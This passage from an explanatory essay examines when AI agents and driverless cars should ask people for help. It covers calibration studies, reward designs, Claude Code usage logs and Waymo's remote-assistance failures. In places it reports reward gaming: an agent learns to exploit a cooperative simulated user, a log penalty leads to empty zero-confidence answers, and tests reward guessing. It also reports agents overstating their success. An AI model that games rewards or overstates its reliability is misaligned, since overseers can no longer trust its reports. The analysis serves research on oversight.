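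Without the accuracy figure, the share of right decisions fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%. The 84% also overstates how well the model did, because it averages over several cost ratios, some of them easy. If an error is 50 times as bad as escalating, the threshold is 98%, and any figure in that range almost always leads to the right choice. If an error is four times as bad, the threshold is 75%, at the edge of the range, and the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The model had learned the third step, but the first two steps are for finding the chance of success, which the prompt had supplied and nobody supplies outside a test. Estimating it is difficult. In *KOLAB*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6 reached an F1 score of only 51.3% at forecasting whether professionals would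 adopt, modify or reject an AI agent's work.

In *ProactiveBench*, De Min and colleagues trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a fixed amount in between for a valid request. If a request earns 0.75, guessing has a higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 75%, so the model has to estimate that chance itself. When a request earned less than a right answer, the average accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, rose from 11.0% to 38.6%. When a request earned as much as a right answer, the same model made about 15 requests per picture and seldom answered. A second model still reached 40.7% when the two rewards were equal.

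Both models had practised only on sketches and cropped photographs, but they improved on the other kinds of picture too. Among those other kinds, accuracy was lowest for objects behind blocks, where the need for help seems most obvious. In the runs just described, the two models reached only 13.6% and 19.3% on these pictures, although both scored 100% when the object was in view. The models chose from a list that already contained a valid request, so this training could not teach the fourth step.

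When training does cover the fourth step, what the agent learns depends on who answers its questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an agent practised with a cooperative simulated user. It learned to repeat vague questions such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", because the simulated user revealed the next part of the task in response. The researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training. HiL-Bench avoids the problem in the same way, by refusing to answer broad questions. That protects the test, but real people often answer broad questions gladly, and sometimes a broad question is the best one to ask because it can reveal a gap the agent hasn't noticed.

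Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given only instructions either asked about every request or asked vague questions. They therefore reward knowing when to ask separately from asking useful questions. Each request is labelled ambiguous or clear, and the label determines whether the model should have asked. A question gets a higher reward if the user's reply makes the correct answer more probable. Unlike HiL-Bench, this training can penalise a question about a clear request, but someone must first label the requests and supply the correct answers.

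In all of this training except DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's, the reward came from someone who already knew the right answer or what was missing. The models did not have that information during the tests, so they learned something about where gaps tend to occur and how to ask about them. A company could gather similar training data by recording which questions turned out to matter in its own projects. But those records would contain only the gaps that somebody noticed, and the agents' most common failure was not noticing that something was missing.

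## How well machines judge their own reliability

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a language model to apply the threshold rule. The model did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy figure it put into the formula. A machine that follows the rule asks for help at the right times only if that figure is roughly right. Researchers have therefore compared models' stated confidence with how often they succeed.

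### What a wrong estimate costs

Suppose again that an error is as bad as four questions, so the asking threshold is 75%. A model estimates a 90% chance of being right on a certain kind of case, but it is right only 70% of the time. Since 90% is above the threshold, the model never asks about these cases. Over a thousand of them it makes 300 errors, which are as bad as 1,200 questions, while asking every time would have taken 1,000 questions.

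The same overconfidence is harmless when the model's confidence and its actual accuracy are on the same side of the threshold. A model with 99% confidence and 79% accuracy is still right to act alone, and one with 60% confidence and 40% accuracy is still right to defer to the expert.

Overconfidence can also do more harm in a single case than underconfidence. At worst, an underconfident model wastes one question on a case it would certainly have got right, for a penalty of 1. If an overconfident model acts on a case it would certainly get wrong, it takes a penalty of 4 for the error instead of 1 for asking, a loss of 3. If an error were fifty times as bad as a question, the loss would be 49.

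### Temperature scaling

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo and colleagues found that large neural networks were more confident than they were accurate, unlike a much smaller network from the 1990s. A simple correction, temperature scaling, removed most of the error. Ovadia and colleagues (2019) found that calibration got worse as test data differed more from the training data, even after a correction fitted to familiar data. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues asked language models for the probability that an answer they had just given was right, and trained them to predict whether they would know an answer. Large models did fairly well at both, but their predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of question.

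Temperature scaling divides the raw scores that a network gives to the possible answers by a number T, the temperature, before the network turns them into probabilities. Someone chooses T to fit cases with known answers. With two possible answers, this raises the odds to the power 1/T. A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which a temperature of 2.6 changes to 9^(1/2.6), or about 2.3 to 1, a probability of 70%. The overconfident model above would then ask about these cases. The same temperature turns 95% into about 76%, so the model would still handle those cases alone.

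With two possible answers, cases given 95% confidence stay ranked above cases given 90% at any temperature, so temperature scaling can correct calibration but can't change discrimination.

### A hundred coding tasks

A model's confidence in a single answer is easier to check than an agent's confidence in a long piece of work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models that were current at the start of 2026 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of changes to real software projects. A typical task means editing about four files. One agent attempted each task, and other agents built on the same model estimated its chance of success. They could read the code but not run the tests. The estimates came at several points:

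- Before the work, when the estimating agent had only the task and the existing code.
- During the work, after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After the work, when it could also read the finished change.
- After the work again, with instructions to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

The table shows the average forecasts, with the AUROC in brackets (0.5 is chance).

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
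|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks actually solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Forecast before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| Forecast after the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Forecast after a bug hunt | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

If Gemini's forecast had been 77% on every task, an agent using the 75% threshold would have submitted everything without asking. Its expected loss would have been 0.78 × 4 = 3.12 per task, about three times the loss from asking.

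Most of the mistaken forecasts were too optimistic. The models gave at least a 70% chance of success in 62% of their forecasts on tasks that failed, but gave less than a 30% chance in only 11% of their forecasts on tasks that succeeded. A second opinion from another company's model would have helped little, because on 87% of tasks the three models made the same prediction before starting work, and they were right in only 13% of those cases.

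Reading the finished work did not clearly help either. For one task in the qutebrowser web browser, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it wasn't sure of the exact name of a setting. After reading the finished change, which looked plausible but failed, it estimated 82%. All three models had a slightly higher AUROC before the work than after, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

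A drop in an agent's confidence during a task was usually not a useful warning of failure. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell by 46 percentage points on tasks it went on to solve and by only 38 on tasks it failed. GPT's forecasts fell by about the same amount on both. A rule that called a person whenever confidence dropped would have been as likely to interrupt good work as bad. Kaddour and colleagues call this doubt uninformative, though Gemini was a partial exception, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 to 0.64 as it worked.

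Telling the models to hunt for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three. In one task, a change added a field to a list in a library catalogue. The ordinary reviewer found this consistent with the rest of the code and gave the change an 85% chance of success. The bug hunter traced the data further, noticed that a later function would drop the field, and gave it 25%. The change failed. The more thorough review cost 52 cents per task instead of 23.

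### Why rescaling does not fix asking

The bug hunt lowered GPT's forecasts by nearly the same amount on successes (11 points) as on failures (12 points), so it gave the user almost no new information about which tasks had failed. Kaddour and colleagues improved GPT's calibration far more with Platt scaling, which fits a curve with two adjustable numbers to convert stated confidence into observed success. Platt scaling cut the average gap between confidence and success from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug hunt cut it only to 0.30. But the curve keeps the forecasts in the same order, so the AUROC remained at 0.58.

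A set of 100 tasks can illustrate how this would affect a user of the agent. The agent would solve 35 of them alone, and an error is again assumed to be as bad as four questions.

| How the agent decides | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Does everything alone | 260 |
| Asks about everything | 100 |
| Uses calibrated forecasts with an AUROC of 0.58 | about 100 |
| Uses calibrated forecasts with an AUROC of 0.9 | about 89 |
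| Always knows which tasks it would fail | 65 |

The third and fourth rows assume that the scores for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.58, nearly all the corrected forecasts lie close to 35% and almost none reaches 75%, so the agent asks about every task, including the 35 it would have solved. That result is far better than 260, but the user could have got it by ignoring the agent's forecasts. Even with an AUROC of 0.9, the agent would do only about 19 of the tasks alone, and get two of those wrong.

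Discrimination therefore matters more than calibration for a learner that is often wrong, as long as someone can correct the calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) disagree in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. They consider AUROC less useful in practice because a model that inflates all its confidence figures by the same amount keeps the same AUROC. This is a good objection when a person uses a model once and has only its stated confidence to judge by. But a company that runs an agent on thousands of similar tasks can keep records and correct the figures, as Ben's supervisor could in the first section.

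The bug hunt may have added information to Gemini's and Claude's forecasts that rescaling could not. Gemini's forecasts fell by 18 points on tasks it failed and 5 on tasks it solved, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Neither difference is statistically significant, since Gemini solved only 22 tasks and Claude 27.

### A hundred open conjectures

A study of a newer model found similar overconfidence, but the model was better at distinguishing problems it would solve from those it wouldn't. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave a probability for each, then spent about three weeks trying to prove or disprove them. After the researchers removed problems found to be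 already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's forecasts implied that it would solve about 54 of these, but it solved nine.

| Stated chance | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The usual summary of such a table is the expected calibration error, which is the average of the gaps in the rows, weighted by the number of problems in each row. Here it is (42 × 0.477 + 19 × 0.568 + 17 × 0.548 + 8 × 0.450 + 1 × 0.900) / 87, or 0.51. A forecast of 50% for every problem would have scored better for accuracy than the model's forecasts did.

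The model's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.71, however. It solved four of the 17 problems with a forecast of 75% or more (24%), compared with 7% of the rest. A mathematician with limited computing time would therefore benefit from starting with the problems that have the highest forecasts. But the model shouldn't be left to decide alone which problems it can reliably solve, because no row of the table has a success rate near 75%.

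Part of the overconfidence is again regression to the mean. The model chose the problems for which its own estimate was high, and such a list will contain many estimates that are too high by chance, even if the errors average out over all problems. This effect seems unlikely to explain a gap of 51 points, and Khaitan and colleagues describe a more specific fault. The model often reduced a conjecture to a smaller claim and treated the reduction as nearly a proof. On the problem it rated at 90%, it never proved the remaining inequalities.

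The AUROC is uncertain because it depends on only nine successes, and five of those came from two groups of linked problems that the same idea solved. Failed attempts are also easier to detect here than in most work, because every claimed solution came with a computer-checked proof. The model's overconfidence wasted computing time but did not lead anyone to accept a false theorem.

### The same confidence on easy and hard questions

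In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six models 41 questions about an invented collection of financial documents. In one version the models received only the documents that held the answer, and in the other they had to search the whole collection. Each model answered every question three times and rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence rating of at least 90. The average rating was 98.5, and 83% of the answers were right. On an easier quiz about reading charts, its average rating was 97.9, and 97% of its answers were right. Because its ratings barely changed, the model looked almost perfectly calibrated on the chart quiz but overconfident by about 16 points on the document questions. A calibration figure describes a model on a particular set of questions, so a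 user with harder questions can't rely on it.

Anthropic's Fable 5 gave more varied and more informative ratings. It rated 97 of its 123 answers at 90 or above, with an average rating of 94.5, and 95% of those answers were right. Of the 20 answers it rated from 80 to 89, only 65% were right. Under the 75% threshold, it would give those 20 answers without asking, at an expected cost of 1.4 each. A user who noticed this could have Fable 5 ask whenever its rating was below 90, which would lower the total cost from 52 with no questions to 46. When the model had to search the whole collection, the same cut-off would have lowered the cost from 92 to 73. A cut-off between bands could not help GPT-5.6-sol on the first version of the test, because all its ratings fell in the top band.

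These comparisons come from a small test by one author at a company, and the automatic grader made errors. It sometimes rejected "$8.4M" when the answer key had "$8.4 million". After a provisional correction, the share of the six models' wrong answers with a rating of 80 or more fell from 72% to about 50%, so some of the apparent overconfidence came from grading errors. Sánchez declines to rank the models because most of the differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

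### When every option is wrong

A machine should also detect when none of the answers offered is right. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested this with 5,314 questions about American court opinions. Each question showed a passage that cites an earlier case and asked which of five statements gave that case's holding, the legal point it decided. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with one from another case, so the correct choice was a sixth option, "none of the listed holdings".

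GPT-6 Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model, chose a wrong holding in 67% of those questions. When the right holding was present, it wrongly chose "none" in just 3%. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose a wrong holding in 81%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 38%. These models ran with a single prompt at their lowest nonzero reasoning settings, so they might do better at higher ones. In legal work, a wrong holding can end up in a court filing, while a needless "none" means a lawyer spends time looking something up.

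Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The results show that a model that abstains often is not necessarily good at telling when it should. The most cautious model, Jev from the company TypeSafe, chose a wrong holding in only 30% of the questions without a right one, but it also chose "none" in 26% of the questions where the right holding was present. Perplexity's pplx-decider chose a wrong holding in 57% of the questions without a right one, yet its probabilities separated the two kinds of question better. The AUROC of its probability for "none" was 0.89, compared with 0.78 for Jev. A user could get a better trade-off than Jev offers by moving pplx-decider's threshold to make it more cautious.

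Two models together did better than either alone. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider agreed, and sent the rest to a person, the share of wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4%, but the share of needless checks rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. If a wrong citation counts as four times as bad as a needless check, the weighted error total per 100 questions falls from about 77 to about 50. The combination worked because the two models made different mistakes, whereas the coding models in Kaddour and colleagues' study mostly made the same ones, at least before the work began.

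### Exams that reward guessing

One explanation for models' overconfidence is that developers grade them like students in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of people who are not famous, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should in theory make up at least about a fifth of the birthdays it gives, even if the text contains no errors. The proof shows that a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a given statement is valid.

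Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. Suppose a model is certain of the answer to 60 questions out of 100 and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains on those 40, it gets 60% right and makes no errors. If it guesses, it gets 64% right on average and makes 36 errors. A developer who chooses between versions by accuracy will choose the one that guesses. Such a test scores asking the same as an error, so the threshold rule gives a threshold of zero, as it did for the pupils whose tutoring program penalised hints and mistakes equally.

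In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) cite a test of factual questions on which OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, although more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made many fewer errors because it often abstained. The researchers also tried generating two answers with each of four leading models and abstaining if the answers disagreed. This reduced errors in every model, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer interested only in accuracy would reject it.

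This shows that developers have a reason to build models that guess, but not how much of today's overconfidence that reason explains. Developers also have few occasions to notice the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures.

### Telling a model how it will be scored

The proposed remedy is to state the scoring rule in each question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.75, the confidence threshold for answering is again 75%. Kalai and colleagues argue that such "open rubrics" would let models guess when guessing is useful and abstain when it isn't.

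This requires models to follow the rule, which four leading models of late 2025 did only partly. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that they abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but that at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than a model that never answers.

Moon then tested smaller open models, mainly with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and found that their abstentions depended little on the threshold. With the rule alone and a 75% threshold, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", they abstained on 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, raising the threshold made the models abstain slightly less. One model made contradictory decisions on 40% of questions, for example by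 declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a higher one.

The models could have had the right policy but misjudged their chances of being right. To check, Moon told them the probability that their answer was right and asked whether to give it or abstain. They scored 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means switching between answering and abstaining exactly as the rule requires. These models seem to respond to the mention of abstaining rather than to the stakes. A developer who measured only how often they abstained would have thought the extra line had made them cautious.

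A separate program can apply the threshold instead. Moon had each model estimate whether its answer was right, rescaled the estimate using questions with known answers, and let the program decide whether to answer. At a threshold of 50%, this system answered 46% of questions and got 71% of those right. The models answered only 7% when they decided for themselves with the extra line. The program scored clearly higher at this threshold, but at 75% its advantage was too small to be sure of.

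The rescaling also had to be fitted on questions similar to those it was used on. When Moon fitted it on general trivia and used it on questions that include many obscure subjects, the system answered 29% of them at the 75% threshold and scored worse than if it had answered none. Ovadia and colleagues had found the same weakness in temperature scaling seven years earlier.

Training one of the models to follow the rule did not work well either. Moon trained it on thresholds of 50% and 90%. At an untrained threshold of 30%, where it should have answered more questions than at 50%, it answered 17% instead of 31%. At 75% it answered only 1%, but this rose above 90% when Moon added an instruction to keep the reply short. A version trained on four thresholds behaved more consistently, but the same instruction again made it answer almost everything.

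### What later training does to confidence

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on examples of good answers and then on people's or other models' preferences between answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that this later training worsens their calibration. The later training also teaches models to hold a conversation, and the resulting models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user suggests it. Kaddour and colleagues found a mixed pattern in code, where GPT rated its own changes 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's changes higher than its own.

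Moon compared the stages directly in four families of open models. Training on preferences raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by about 9 points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. Temperature scaling removed almost all of the difference, and the AUROC was nearly the same before and after preference training. In these models, then, preference training seems to have made the probabilities more extreme without changing how well they distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and this kind of error is the easiest to correct.

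Confidence that a model states in words may be harder to correct. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected answers to mathematics problems from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 50%, and the wrong answers had high stated confidence too. As with Ana's constant 70%, rescaling can't separate answers that all have the same stated confidence.

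### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Developers can instead reward accurate confidence during training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have a model give an answer and a probability q that it is right. The reward is

R = z − (q − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1. A wrong answer with no confidence earns 0.

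Suppose the model is right 70% of the time. If its stated confidence is 90%, its average reward is 0.7 − (0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9²) = 0.45. If its stated confidence is 70%, the average is 0.7 − (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) = 0.49, the maximum for this accuracy. In general, if the model is right with probability p, its average reward is highest when its stated confidence is p, and that reward is p². Because p² grows with p, getting more answers right also raises the reward.

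The squared penalty is important for this. A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest confidence in a given answer, but it grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%. With that penalty, a model that has a 20% chance of being right and says so scores about −0.30 on average, while a model that deliberately gives a wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the squared penalty removes this incentive because it has an upper limit. Damani and colleagues showed the effect on a small prediction task. With the squared penalty, the model got 34% right and its calibration error was 0.02. With the logarithmic penalty, it almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, so its calibration was perfect even though it got nothing right.

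Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with the squared penalty on mathematics problems, then tested it on other mathematics problems and on general questions about facts and reasoning. They also tried CalibSFT, a preparatory step of their own.

| | Mathematics: calibration error | Mathematics: AUROC | General questions: calibration error | General questions: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
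| Original model | 34.4 points | 0.72 | 46.9 points | 0.66 |
| Reward for right answers only | 31.5 | 0.73 | 51.5 | 0.64 |
| Reward for calibrated confidence | 14.5 | 0.82 | 31.2 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT first, then that reward | 8.6 | 0.86 | 18.2 | 0.71 |

The reward for calibrated confidence improved both measures, and accuracy in mathematics also rose. Wang and colleagues report that discrimination did not increase during this training, which is hard to reconcile with the rise from 0.72 to 0.82 in their final results. The trained model still adjusted its confidence too little for difficulty. Its accuracy was 39% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

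They trace this to reinforcement learning, in which the model learns only from the confidence figures it produces, and it hardly ever produces a low one. If it outputs "30%" once in a thousand answers, training has few chances to reveal that 30% would have earned a higher reward. Wang and colleagues prove that the pressure to change a figure's probability is proportional to how often the model uses that figure.

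CalibSFT therefore teaches the model to use the whole range of confidence levels before training with rewards begins. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each answer's target confidence is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of (0.6 + 1)/2 = 80% and the wrong ones get (0.6 + 0)/2 = 30%. The training set contains equal numbers of answers at each target. The model learns the confidence figures from all of these answers but learns the reasoning only from the right ones, so that it doesn't learn to repeat its mistakes.

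On general questions, which neither kind of training covered, the final results were worse on both measures. The calibration error was still 18 points after both steps, and CalibSFT without the reward lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. The best AUROC, 0.71, equals that of the simulated model in the first section, which had to withhold about half of its correct answers to avoid most of its errors. Qwen3-8B has more errors to avoid, because it gets 54% of these questions wrong, compared with 25% for the simulated model.

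## Records of help requests in everyday use

Tests of calibration use tasks with known answers. Companies that run agents and driverless cars also record help requests in ordinary work, where the tasks are real and the people who answer have other things to do. These records can show how often a machine asks for help, but nobody grades the tasks afterwards, so it is much harder to tell whether the machine asked at the right times.

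### Half a million coding sessions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions in which people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions, so a Claude model rated the complexity of each task and sorted the reasons for each pause.

As tasks became more complex, the agent asked for clarification more often and people interrupted it more often. In the main text, Anthropic reports that the agent asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In its summary of the findings, it instead reports that on the most complex tasks the agent asks more than twice as often as users interrupt it.

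These are different claims, though both can be true. If the agent asked in 4% of simple tasks and 10% of complex ones, while people interrupted in 3% and 4.5%, both ratios would be above two. If people instead interrupted in 8% of complex tasks, only the first claim would hold. According to the chart's caption, questions increase faster than interruptions, which fits either claim. The main text gives the ratios without the underlying rates, so we can't tell from it whether the agent asks in a tenth of complex tasks or in half of them.

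Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty. But complex tasks involve more decisions, so an agent without any sense of uncertainty could also ask for help more than twice as often on them. If it stopped at random on 2% of its decisions, it would ask at least once in 18% of tasks with ten decisions and in 45% of tasks with thirty.

The reasons for stopping are more informative. The table shows the most common ones.

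| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
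| To get missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Some of these stops require little self-assessment, because an agent without a password can't log in, however confident it is. Only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, the kind of gap most benchmarks test. When the agent offers a choice between approaches, it has at least found more than one way to proceed, and the user gets a question that is easy to answer.

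### Questions that leave no record

Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, as agents often did on HiL-Bench. It also acknowledges that product features may affect the results. One such feature is Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it changes any code. When a user turns this on, the agent will probably offer choices between approaches more often, regardless of how uncertain it is.

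The logs are least informative about questions that the agent should have asked but didn't. The closest evidence is the 32% of interruptions in which people supplied context or a correction. People interrupted between 5% and 9% of turns, where a turn is the work the agent does before it next stops. If the 32% applies to all users, they supplied context or a correction in roughly 2% to 3% of turns. Some of these interruptions concerned things the agent could have asked about. But the figure leaves out mistakes that users noticed only after the agent had finished, or never noticed.

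To estimate how often the agent went ahead when it should have asked, researchers would have to sample turns in which it asked no question and have someone who knew what the user wanted check the work. The Australian general practice records also don't show how often someone should have asked for help but didn't.

### From approving to interrupting

During the study, Claude Code needed permission for each action by default. These prompts appear whether or not the agent has doubts, so they are more like the hospital's standing rule about stroke patients than a trainee's phone call. Users can turn them off. New users let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. However, more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

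Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch for trouble, which would be a move towards expert-gated help. This is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. The most experienced group also used the agent unusually often. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. People who preferred to supervise the agent less closely may have used it more.

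A separate sample covers agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the classifier sometimes detected a person who wasn't there. Checking every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so it matters more on long tasks that the agent asks for help at the right moments.

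### Cars that phone a friend

Driverless cars also ask people for help, usually with a narrow question. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares the company's system to phoning a friend. If traffic cones are confusing, the car can ask a remote worker which lane they close. The worker can look through the car's cameras, rewind the video, and answer the question or suggest a path. This is a query because the car keeps driving itself and can reject the advice.

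According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. They respond only when a car sends a request and do not watch the cars continuously. Such a small staff could hardly provide expert-gated help, since each worker would have to watch dozens of cars at once.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote workers. Waymo replied that an exchange usually lasts seconds, after which the worker returns to a general pool (reproduced alongside Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Its cars may ask even when they could confidently continue, and they resolve most of their questions before anyone answers. Waymo has therefore chosen to have its cars ask readily, which produces many requests that turn out to be unnecessary. This works well as long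 as someone is usually free to answer.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles ask for help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo said requests per mile had fallen considerably as its software improved, but treated the figures as a trade secret. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the cars are learning to drive without help or how close the staff are to the number of requests they can handle.

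### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

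More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency services also had trouble reaching Waymo by phone. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline.

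If 1,000 cars request help at the same moment and each answer takes half a minute, 70 workers need about seven minutes to clear the backlog. The last car may then reach another dark signal at the next junction and need help again. The workers also serve other cities. These figures are only an illustration, because Waymo hasn't published the number of requests or how long each one took.

The asking threshold from the first section assumes that asking a question is always equally bad. In a power cut, asking becomes worse with every car that joins the queue. Suppose an error is normally 1,000 times as bad as a question, so a car should ask unless it is at least 99.9% sure. If the wait makes each question ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 99%. A car that is 99.5% sure should ask on an ordinary day but go ahead during the power cut. A car that considers only its own delay will still ask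 too often, because its request also delays every car behind it in the queue.

Human apprentices ask for help less when they notice that a supervisor is busy, though sometimes they hold back when they should ask. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that its cars sent fewer requests as the queue grew. The cars also run the same software, so a situation that causes one to request help will probably cause hundreds to do so at the same time. A hospital's trainees differ more in what they know, so they are less likely to all need the same senior doctor within minutes of each other.

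Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be operational management rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. It is now giving cars information about power cuts so they can cross more decisively. In effect, the whole fleet will get one answer without each car having to ask. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it reduces the number of available cars when its remote workers are overstretched.

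It's unclear how much of the disruption the backlog caused. Waymo attributes the citywide gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut and the dead traffic lights. San Francisco told the state regulator that its own records could not fully show how the cars affected the emergency response. But the effects were serious enough to show that stopping to wait for an expert isn't always safe. A stationary car can block an ambulance, whereas a patient can usually stay in bed while a trainee phones a senior.

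### Tired and distracted experts

A machine that asks an expert for help may get a wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It asked a remote worker whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this account, which is preliminary, and the US transport safety investigators have not yet determined the cause. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. Although the car stopped and asked a clear question, the wrong answer made it less safe than if it had stayed where it was.

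We don't know whether this worker was tired or hurried. Aurora's remote workers have 12-hour day or night shifts, and the example shifts in Waymo's reply last nine hours. Both companies have programmes to manage fatigue, but neither reply includes error rates by hour of the shift. Waymo measures its workers on speed as well as accuracy, which seems sensible when cars are waiting but could discourage workers from checking the video again.

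The evidence is better for people who approve the actions of coding agents. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of these actions are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore tested whether people would notice dangerous commands among the safe ones. Hyrax, a software website, reports that testers caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic reviewer caught 89%, and its performance did not decline.

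Anthropic was arguing for automatic review when it published these results, and people may be more careful when a command could damage their own work. Even so, the decline within a session fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. Asking too often can then make the expert less reliable, as well as taking up time, which leaves fewer cases where asking is worthwhile.

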